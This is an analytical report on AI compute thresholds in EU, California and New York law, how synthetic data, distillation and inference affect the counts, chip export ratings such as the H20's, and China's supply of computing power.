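Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. A model performs about two operations per active parameter to generate a token and six to train on it. If a developer keeps one of every ten answers it generates, and all are about the same length, generating each token it keeps takes about 20 operations per parameter. If the same model does both, generating the data therefore takes more than three times as much computing as training on it. In a similar example from the Commission, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the computing used to generate all 100.

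In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program updates the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The attempts can be very long, so a developer that counted only the operations used to update the weights would miss much of the total.

The exception for public data creates an odd loophole, because a developer could exclude the compute used to generate its synthetic data by publishing that data. The Commission made the exception because it may be impossible to distinguish published synthetic data from everything else on the internet. Publishing would give competitors access to the data, which should discourage most companies from using the loophole.

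The Commission excludes computing that helps only through what people learn from it, so an abandoned experiment doesn't count, even if it taught the engineers how to build the final model. DeepSeek's chip-hours likewise leave out earlier research and trial runs. The company also reported that it never had to go back to an earlier state of the model. Other developers may have to, and neither text covers the steps they lose and repeat.

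### The thresholds and their status

The United States had a federal training threshold for about 15 months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and set a separate threshold for data centres. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace both numbers with better definitions. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*), but the 10²⁶ threshold survived in state law.

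California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that trains one must publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

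New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an overhauled version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The overhauled Act defines large developers by California's revenue test instead of by compute (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Compute still determines which models the law covers, and the threshold is still 10²⁶ operations (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026).

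| Rule | Threshold | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ | Report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | In force; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Publish information and report incidents; further duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
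| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)). The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Ansari's *Beyond Training*, a survey from September 2026, still lists 10²⁵ operations as the threshold in force.

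The EU also has a lower threshold. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Providers of general-purpose models have duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. However, a system trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be. Training DeepSeek-V3 took far more than 10²³ operations, so the rules for general-purpose models cover it if DeepSeek offers it in Europe.

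RAISE Act 2.0, which New York legislators introduced at the end of October 2026, relies less on compute. It would cover frontier model developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years (StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)). The spending test would apply to well-funded companies that have little revenue because they haven't released a product.

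It is hard to know how many models are above each threshold. Bot Mutiny notes that New York's law and the state's announcement don't name any company or product. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that governments have relied on developers' own figures and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them. According to Caputo, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and similar models already fall under the EU's rules. Fewer models will have reached 10²⁶ operations, which the largest training runs probably passed only in 2025.

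### Why regulators count operations at all

Heim and Koessler's case for the threshold as a first filter depends partly on timing, because developers can estimate training compute before there is a model to test for capabilities. The EU requires a developer to make this estimate before the main training run starts, when it is booking the chips anyway. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ operations, the developer's notification to the Commission must give the number to two significant figures and explain the method. If the estimate is lower, the developer has to keep monitoring the total.

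Another reason the Commission gives for using training compute is that it combines a model's size and the amount of data in one number, so the law doesn't need a separate limit for each. A limit on size alone, for example, would have missed the 600-million-parameter model above.

Critics of compute thresholds don't dispute that they are convenient. According to Ansari's summary, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. In early 2025, Caputo argued that most AI laws assumed developers would keep improving models mainly through larger pre-training runs. But leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, and good training text was running short, so they were turning to "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before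 answering. If that continued, he expected more companies to reach the frontier by more varied routes, and a threshold that picks out a few giant training runs would miss some of them.

Caputo thought the AI Act might miss the new methods unless regulators stretched the phrase about cumulative compute "quite far". The Commission did stretch it a few months later, to include synthetic data and later training. The largest runs also kept growing. His objection is therefore weaker for compute that has moved from pre-training to later stages of training, which the EU and California now both count, but it remains strong for improvements that need little or no training compute.

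### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. DeepSeek-V3 is one example. Zhao and colleagues compare it with Meta's Llama 405B, a dense model from the same year. Llama needs 2,448 billion operations per training token, and V3 needs 250 billion, about a tenth as many. At 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Caputo gives for leading models of the time, training a model like Llama takes 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU's threshold. Counted the same way, V3 took 3.7 × 10²⁴. Yet the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says V3 was the better model, and describes even the version before post-training as the strongest open model of its kind.

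So within a year, anyone could download both a model above the line and a better one below it. This comparison covers only two models and relies on DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks, so it doesn't give a general rate of progress. But if developers can cut the operations needed by a factor of ten, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations takes only 10²⁵, and the California and New York laws no longer cover it.

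One remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models on a broad set of capabilities and adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level with less compute than before. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues instead recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ operations and reviewing it periodically. The compute used to train leading models has been doubling about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so the higher threshold would offset less than two years of growth.

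Disagreement over whether the threshold should rise or fall comes from different views of its purpose. If it is meant to catch any model that could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon, the danger starts at a roughly fixed level of ability, and the threshold should fall as that level takes less compute to reach. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models at any given time, it should rise as those models advance. The AI Act is closer to the second aim. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission accepts that this level will change.

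The fixed threshold therefore gets easier to rebut over time. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ but falls well short of the leaders can send the Commission benchmark results and ask for an exemption, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. Good safeguards don't support an exemption, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk rather than a sign that there is none. The developer's duties continue while it waits for the decision. A dangerous model below 10²⁵ gets the label only if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

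The law can also change. The Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether developers can tell in advance that a law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. But the department can only make recommendations to the legislature. If the compute used by leading models doubles every six months, it would quadruple between annual reviews.

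### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of a more capable "parent" model, so that the new model acquires some of the parent's abilities without repeating the parent's training. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, into V3 during V3's post-training, and reports that V3 became notably better at reasoning. All of V3's post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours. At the utilisation DeepSeek's engineers measured, that is about 7 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold.

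The Commission leaves the parent model's training out of the count but includes the operations used to generate its output, if the data stays private. Generating the output can take many operations. Suppose a company uses a parent model with 200 billion active parameters, which took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, to generate 10 trillion tokens. The company then trains a new model with 30 billion parameters on them.

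| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the parent | | 5 × 10²⁵ (not counted) |
| Generating the data | 2 × 200 billion × 10 trillion | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the new model | 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Total for the new model | | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

Including the generated data more than triples the count, but the new model is still below 10²⁵ operations, however much of the parent's ability it has learned. Counting the parent as well would put every small model distilled from a large one over the threshold, and many of those are harmless. It would also require developers to know how much compute was used to train other companies' parent models.

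Distillation is one of several ways to build on earlier training. Ansari lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for getting around a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra computing after training. The EU guidelines address much of the first three, because a developer that starts from existing weights must count the computing used to produce them. Under SB 53, the count for a modified model also includes its original training. But the law's duties apply only to a developer that itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, so a small company that fine-tunes someone else's very large model isn't covered.

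### Capability bought after training

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and picking the best. Neither adds to the training count. Ansari found no training threshold that attaches a duty to this use of computing, and suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that compensates with more inference. If so, the second model would be below every threshold for advanced models. But these figures only illustrate the idea, and the amount of training that extra inference can replace probably varies a lot between tasks. Picking the best of many attempts works well for a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, but helps less when it is hard to tell which attempt is best.

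Making many attempts at a single problem takes little computation compared with pre-training. DeepSeek-V3 performs about 74 billion operations per token it generates, not counting attention. A hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each take 7.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about one part in 44 million of its pre-training. Even if a law counted the inference for one very hard problem, it would not noticeably change the training total.

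Across all its users, a popular model can eventually use as many operations as its training did. V3 would match its own pre-training after generating about 44 trillion tokens, three times as many as DeepSeek trained it on. Whether a model crossed a threshold on total use would therefore depend mostly on how many customers it has. Such a threshold would burden a widely used homework helper and miss a criminal group running a few thousand long attempts at a cyberattack.

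Two other changes after release have a similar effect. Developers connect models to tools, memory and other software so that they can work as agents, and they compress models to run on ordinary computers. Ansari accepts that a training threshold is still useful for deciding which models to look at first, which is close to Heim and Koessler's position. They disagree on how much policy governments should base on it. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of finished models and found that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already use. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates, and none was adequate against a capable state. Many also do little once people run downloaded weights on their own machines.

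The EU can consider some of this when it looks at an individual model. The European Commission advises developers that contest the label to describe which tools the model is likely to use and how much text it can handle at once. Developers below the threshold don't have to submit this information. New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would go further by letting a state office limit the computing that developers use for automated AI research as well as for training (StateScoop). Such research consists largely of running finished models, so the limit would cover computing that a training threshold leaves out.

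## Converting chip ratings into training runs

Dividing a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by the bit length removes the weighting and gives the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second. With that speed, the method of counting operations from the chips becomes

operations = (aggregate TPP ÷ bit length) × 10¹² × utilisation × seconds.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' ratings. For 10,000 H100s, each rated at 15,832, it is 158.32 million. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, which is close to what DeepSeek's engineers measured for V3, these chips perform

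(158.32 × 10⁶ ÷ 16) × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

At that speed they reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 2.53 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay under the US thresholds. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to IFP, an American think tank, so its TPP is 2,368. The same number of H20s takes more than six months.

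| 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation | Aggregate TPP | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 158 million | 29 days | 292 days |
| A100, 16-bit | 50 million | 93 days | 927 days |
| H20, 16-bit | 24 million | 196 days | 1,955 days |
| H20, 8-bit | 24 million | 98 days | 978 days |

The H20 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is the same in both rows but the training time is half as long in the 8-bit row. This assumes that utilisation stays at 40% and that the developer can do all the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek used them for only part of the arithmetic in training V3. If a third of the operations had to stay at 16 bits, the H20s would need about 130 days to reach 10²⁵.

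The formula can also overstate the 16-bit speed of chips that are especially fast at short bit lengths. Suppose a chip performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 6,000 trillion at 4 bits. Its TPP is 24,000, because the rule takes the highest result, here 6,000 × 4. Dividing 24,000 by 16 gives 1,500 trillion operations per second, 50% more than the chip can do at 16 bits. For such a chip, the 16-bit speed on the data sheet is a better starting point than TPP.

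### What each threshold leaves open

A chip threshold limits only the TPP of each chip and leaves the rest of the formula to the buyer. IFP's example from April 2025 shows how much the number of chips matters. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.33 million chips at $12,000 each. If all of them could have worked on one training run at 40% utilisation, they would have passed 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days, although each chip was below the limits for 3A090. (Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the US government considered H20 exports a violation of a separate rule on supercomputers.)

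A training threshold applies only to the total number of operations, so a developer that reports 10²⁵ may have used 10,000 H100s for a month, 1,000 H100s for ten months, or 66,900 H20s for a month.

To turn a chip threshold into a limit on training, a government would also have to cap the number of chips and the time they run. Suppose it allowed a developer 10,000 H20s for 100 days. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the EU's threshold. At 8 bits and the same utilisation, they could perform 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. Even with both caps, the government would have to make assumptions about bit length and utilisation. A limit on aggregate TPP, such as the 12 million in BIS's November 2026 rule, accounts for the number of chips and their ratings but not how long they run.

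### Training with many weaker chips

The table uses the same utilisation for every chip. But utilisation tends to fall as a developer adds chips, so replacing 10,000 H100s would probably take more than 66,900 H20s. If utilisation fell from 40% to 25%, for example, it would take 107,000.

One reason is that chips have to exchange results. Suppose each training step takes ten seconds of arithmetic and one second of communication. With four times as many chips, the arithmetic takes 2.5 seconds, but if communication still takes one second, the step takes 3.5 seconds instead of 11. Four times the TPP then makes training only 3.1 times as fast. Engineers can reduce the loss by doing some of the communication during the arithmetic, and DeepSeek reached about 39% utilization even with the H800's slower links.

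The H20 can exchange about three times as much data per operation as the A100. IFP gives its link speed as up to 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100, and it does less than half as much arithmetic per second. But these links connect chips within a server, and a run on tens of thousands of chips also depends on the slower network between servers.

Failures matter more in larger clusters too. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average, and each failure sets the whole cluster back 15 minutes while engineers replace the chip and restart from the last saved state. A cluster of 10,000 chips then fails every 4.4 hours and loses about 5% of its time. A cluster of 66,900 chips fails every 39 minutes and loses 28%. A developer can reduce these losses by keeping spare chips ready and saving the model's state more often, but these measures become more important when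 the chips are weaker.

IFP tried to infer the size of a real H20 cluster from the length of a training run. Tencent reportedly trained its Hunyuan-Large model with 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The US supercomputer rule would have limited a compact cluster to about 2,700 H20s. A cluster of that size would have needed about 113 days for the run at 90% utilisation, or 253 days at 40%. IFP estimates four to nine months, and thinks even the fastest realistic run would have taken much closer to nine. Given what DeepSeek's engineers measured, 90% looks implausible. IFP concludes that Tencent probably had a larger cluster, because it doubts the company would have waited so long. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, partly because Tencent's published instructions mention H20s only for fine-tuning.

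Chinese developers have also trained models on domestic chips. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, gives five examples and reports that a growing number of labs are trying to move earlier phases of training onto such chips. To make up for weaker chips, Huawei sells systems that connect many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 contains 384 Ascend 910C chips, and it designed the Atlas 950 SuperPod to hold 8,192 of its newer Ascend 950s. Competing Nvidia systems contain 72 chips.

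The total TPP of a country's chips can overstate how much training its developers can do. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reported that China was short of advanced computing while some of its weaker chips sat underused because of incompatible software, poor scheduling and a mismatch between the computing on offer and what customers needed. Even if idle chips have the same total TPP as a cluster of H100s, their utilisation is zero for a developer whose software doesn't run on them.

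Chips in different places are harder still to combine. Sending one 16-bit update for each of V3's 671 billion parameters means moving 1.3 trillion bytes. Even at 45 billion bytes per second, the speed of the chip-to-chip link in the Google DeepMind textbook's example, that takes 30 seconds. The sites can exchange updates less often, but their copies of the model then diverge between exchanges. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on verifying how people use AI chips, are uncertain whether developers can spread training across data centres. They think training a leading model across large numbers of home computers will probably never work. But they expect that someone could stockpile individually legal chips and build a powerful cluster from them.

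### A higher price, not a ceiling

A lower chip rating makes a training run more expensive but not impossible. Matching the rated performance of 10,000 H100s takes 66,900 H20s, which cost about $800 million at $12,000 each. The extra chips also need more servers, network equipment, space and electricity. If an H20 used half as much power as an H100, the H20 cluster would still use 3.3 times as much power as the H100 cluster.

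A developer that can't afford more chips can run the ones it has for longer, but its competitors will have moved on to larger runs by the time it finishes. In the 167 extra days that 10,000 H20s need to reach 10²⁵ operations, the compute used for the largest training runs would nearly double if it kept growing at its recent rate. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same chips more than five years, so a developer seems very unlikely to start one.

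Budgets, supply and competition limit how many chips developers can use and how long they can run them, even though the chip rule does not. These limits therefore differ between companies and change from year to year.

### Why the costs may still bind

The best argument that these costs hold China back comes from McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published after the December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales. Using more chips works only if a developer can get them, and McGuire argues that China can't make nearly enough. Export controls on chipmaking equipment limit both the quality and the number of chips it can make. To compare Huawei with Nvidia, McGuire multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it was likely to make. The table shows the more generous estimate for Huawei.

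| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's output rises from 18% to 40% of Nvidia's by number of chips, but its share of computing power falls because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. By McGuire's lower estimate, the share is already under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by then, it would have less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

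These are forecasts from company roadmaps, and China's supply in 2026 may have been larger than McGuire expected. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) puts it at 3.5 million AI chips, including about a million made abroad, against demand of more than five million. The supply figure includes chips from several companies besides Huawei and doesn't measure their speed. Chinese companies were also buying Nvidia workstation chips for simpler jobs and renting computing abroad, with Tencent leasing 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia.

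McGuire's comparison of individual chips is less convincing on one point. To show how much better Nvidia's chips are for training, McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as the H100. IFP gives the same figure for inference, so it may not apply to training.

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper in December 2025. A leaked transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder and potential investors gave more detail in July 2026. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. DeepSeek said it was 12 to 18 months behind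 the leading American companies and had about a twentieth of their computing power.

The transcript may not be accurate. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) notes that DeepSeek didn't confirm it was authentic. The Chinese news site Huxiu, which reproduces the text in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), cautions that speech-recognition software produced it and that the numbers may be wrong. Huxiu's summary puts the gap with the leading American companies at one order of magnitude, or about tenfold, rather than twentyfold. But according to sources cited in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026), DeepSeek suspended a funding round days after the remarks spread online, which suggests that investors and the company took them seriously.

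If the figure of 20,000 is right and refers to chips as fast as the H100, DeepSeek could pass the EU's threshold in about 15 days and California's in 146, using all its chips at 40% utilisation. If so, the controls have not put either training threshold out of its reach. But a company with 20 times as much computing could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about a week and then try something else. According to the transcript, the largest current models have around 800 billion active parameters. Training one on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as V3 had, takes 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations and would occupy all of DeepSeek's chips for 105 days, leaving none for experiments or customers. According to Huxiu's summary, DeepSeek's founder attributed the gap in talent to computing, because Chinese researchers get to run fewer experiments.

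The shortage hasn't stopped Chinese companies from building bigger models. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes how lower costs and eager investors are helping developers push further into very large models. DeepSeek also wants to train more on domestic chips. Its founder expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In the leaked remarks, he expected the software problems with Chinese chips to be largely solved within a year and saw production capacity as the only real bottleneck, which fits McGuire's argument about quantity.

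Del Sozzo and colleagues accept that controls make computing power harder and more expensive to obtain in the short term, but doubt that the resulting gap will last. They point to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. McGuire expects the gap to widen at least until 2027. Both could be right, since a gap that eventually closes can still matter a great deal in AI if it lasts a few years.

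Money may be as much of a problem as chips for Chinese AI companies. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder said that money had "never been the problem" and that the bans on chips were. By November 2026, *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) was quoting him as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* finds evidence for both constraints. Tencent's investment fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting chips. In 2026, supply improved and investment across 13 Chinese companies was on course to double to $139 billion. But Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent more cash than they generated in the first half of that year. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects finance to matter more than chips in the long run.

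The effects of chip controls and limited budgets are hard to separate, because a developer limited to weaker chips pays more for every operation and runs out of money sooner. Chinese companies might still train smaller models than American ones if the controls disappeared. Rhodium puts China's spending on AI infrastructure at only 15–20% of the American level, though the controls cause some of that gap, since companies can't spend money on chips they can't buy.

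## Testing the chip rating on inference, the H20 case

The H20 is a poor chip for training large models, since nearly seven are needed to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, but it is good for inference. When each chip runs a finished model for a few users at a time, the H20 is slightly faster than the H100 because it reads its memory faster. The US export rating doesn't measure memory. The US government let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in 2024, stopped the sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. American analysts disagree about whether export controls should cover chips whose main strength is inference.

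### How the H20 stays under the thresholds

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, so whether 3A090 covers it depends on its performance density. Wu, in *H20 Back in the Chinese Market*, describes the H20 as a stripped-down H100. If its die has the same area as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, its performance density is

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9.

Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs* gives the same density, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, so the area is probably right.

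A data-centre chip with this TPP falls under 3A090 only if its density is at least 3.2, so the H20 needs neither a licence nor advance notice under that entry. If it were 1.4% faster, its TPP would reach 2,400, where the density limit drops to 1.6, and exporters would have to give notice. The entry would also cover a chip with the H20's speed on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, because its density would be above 3.2.

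*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reports that Nvidia had H20 samples ready within weeks of the October 2023 rule. Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research organisation, explained in *EMERGENCY POD*, an August 2025 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, that Nvidia kept the chip's arithmetic performance below the limit and maximised memory bandwidth, which had no limit. The H20 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the H100 has five. The figures below come mostly from *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026), an analysis of how to run models efficiently on H20s.

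| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Dense 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.00 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| 8-bit operations per byte read, at full speed | 74 | 590 |

By its export rating, the H20 is 15% of an H100. By memory bandwidth, it is 119% of one.

### Reading prompts and writing answers

A model answers a question in two stages. It first processes the prompt's tokens together, since they are all available from the start. This stage is compute-bound, meaning that the chip's arithmetic speed limits it. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, which is memory-bound because the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each token.

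Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers. Its weights occupy 70 GB, which fits on either chip. The number of times per second that each chip can read them all is

H20: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 57

H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48.

A single user therefore gets 57 tokens per second from the H20, 19% more than the 48 from the H100. With several users, each pass through the weights produces one token for every user, so total output rises with the number of users until the chip reaches its maximum arithmetic rate. Each token takes about 140 billion operations. The H20 can do enough arithmetic for 2,114 tokens per second, a limit it reaches with 37 users. The H100 can do enough for about 14,100 and reaches its limit with about 295 users.

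| Answers generated at once | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 16 | 910 | 770 |
| 37 | 2,110 | 1,770 |
| 44 | 2,110 | 2,110 |
| 128 | 2,110 | 6,130 |
| 300 | 2,110 | 14,100 |

The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous answers. This estimate uses upper limits on each chip's speed and counts only the model's weights. Liu's tests on an H20 cluster reached 81% of the listed memory bandwidth and 89% of the listed 8-bit speed.

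The H100 always processes prompts much faster. A 10,000-token prompt takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, which at full speed is 4.7 seconds on an H20 and 0.7 seconds on an H100. With one user, the H20 then generates each token 3.4 milliseconds faster, so it catches up after about 1,200 tokens. It would be much slower at summarising a long document in a paragraph. With a reasoning model that generates 10,000 tokens before answering, the H20 would finish about half a minute sooner.

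### Stored context

Besides the weights, a chip has to read intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the conversation, which the model needs to write the next token. The model stores these results in a key-value cache rather than recalculating them, and the cache grows with every token. Somala points out in *Ban the H20* that in a long task the cache can take up more memory than the weights.

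If the 70-billion-parameter model stores 160,000 bytes for each token, a conversation of 4,000 tokens takes up 0.64 GB. After loading the weights, an H100 has 10 GB left, enough for 15 such conversations, and an H20 has 26 GB, enough for 40. A single H100 therefore runs out of memory long before it reaches the 44 conversations at which it would overtake the H20.

Companies usually run large models on servers with eight chips, where one copy of the weights takes up a much smaller share of the memory. The next table includes the time needed to read the stored context. It assumes that the chips divide the work perfectly and need no memory for anything else.

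| Set-up | Conversations at once, H20 / H100 | Tokens per second, H20 / H100 |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, 4,000 tokens each | 40 / 15 | 1,670 / 630 |
| Eight chips, 4,000 tokens each | 1,090 / 890 | 16,900 / 37,300 |
| Eight chips, 100,000 tokens each | 43 / 35 | 1,800 / 1,500 |

With short conversations, the H100 server can serve so many users that arithmetic becomes the limit for the H20, and the H100 produces more than twice as much output. With very long conversations, a few users fill the memory, and the H20 again produces more.

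A model's design can shift these results substantially in either direction. DeepSeek's models compress the stored context, by more than 90% according to Somala. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) gives a figure of 35,136 bytes per token for one of them. This compression leaves room for more users, so short and medium-length conversations become limited by arithmetic speed, which favours the H100.

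DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design has the opposite effect, because different tokens use different experts. Liu calculates that a batch of 64 tokens uses about 87% of the experts in a typical layer. The chips therefore read most of the weights but do only a small part of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size would need. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, the H100 would overtake the H20 at about 800 simultaneous answers instead of 44, again counting only 8-bit weights. With 64 answers in progress, Liu estimates that H20s reading memory at 80% of their top speed would use just 12% of their limited arithmetic capacity.

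### The "20% faster" claim and later tests

In November 2023, before the H20 was on sale, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported that it was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Much of the American debate about the chip relies on this figure. IFP later repeated it as a general claim about inference. Somala limits it to low batch sizes, where the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second at peak and has 25% less delay between tokens.

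The difference in memory bandwidth almost exactly accounts for the first number. The second is harder to explain, since bandwidth alone would cut the delay by only 16%. The claim is about generating answers for few users at a time. It doesn't apply to processing prompts or to a busy server with short conversations.

Tests on busy servers favour the H100. Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, runs H20s on a very large scale. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ant's engineers got DeepSeek's R1 model to process 16,500 prompt tokens and write 5,700 answer tokens per second on each eight-chip server. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) reports 52,300 and 22,300 for H100 servers running a DeepSeek model, which is about three times as fast with prompts and four times as fast with answers. The comparison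 is rough, because Ant's prompts were twice as long and its engineers also had to limit how long users waited for each token. But the H100's lead is still much smaller than the 6.7-fold difference in TPP.

At the other extreme, the H20 can come close to the speed of far newer chips. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) tested a later version of the H20 with 141 GB of memory. An eight-chip server writing one answer at a time produced up to 271 tokens per second, compared with a reported 383.7 on Nvidia's B300. The B300 was 1.42 times as fast, although its TPP is more than 20 times the H20's. The engineers running the H20 had tuned their software for this test, and the server had room for only one conversation at the longest context length, a million tokens. They recommend spreading the model over two servers, which is slower for each user but serves more people.

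Nvidia could make the 141 GB version without changing the chip's rating. Heim mentioned rumours of such a chip in 2025 and noted that its arithmetic speed would stay the same while its memory improved. Under 3A090 alone, Nvidia could keep upgrading the memory of a chip for China indefinitely.

### Inference as part of development

Inference matters to a government that wants to slow the development of advanced AI because developers now run models extensively while making new ones. If developers used inference only to sell finished models, the government could mostly ignore it.

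In reinforcement learning, generating rollouts (the model's attempts at a task) depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and adjusting the weights depends on arithmetic speed, according to *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026). Newer systems do the two jobs at the same time on separate groups of chips, so a developer can use a different kind of chip for each.

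In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using three clusters that cost roughly the same to rent: one of 32 H800s, one of 88 H20s, and one with 24 of each. The mixed cluster was at least 1.49 times as fast as either of the others, and up to 2.67 times as fast. Per dollar of rent, the H20 generated 2.72 times as many rollout tokens as the H800, while the H800 processed 3.12 times as many tokens as the H20 in the training step.

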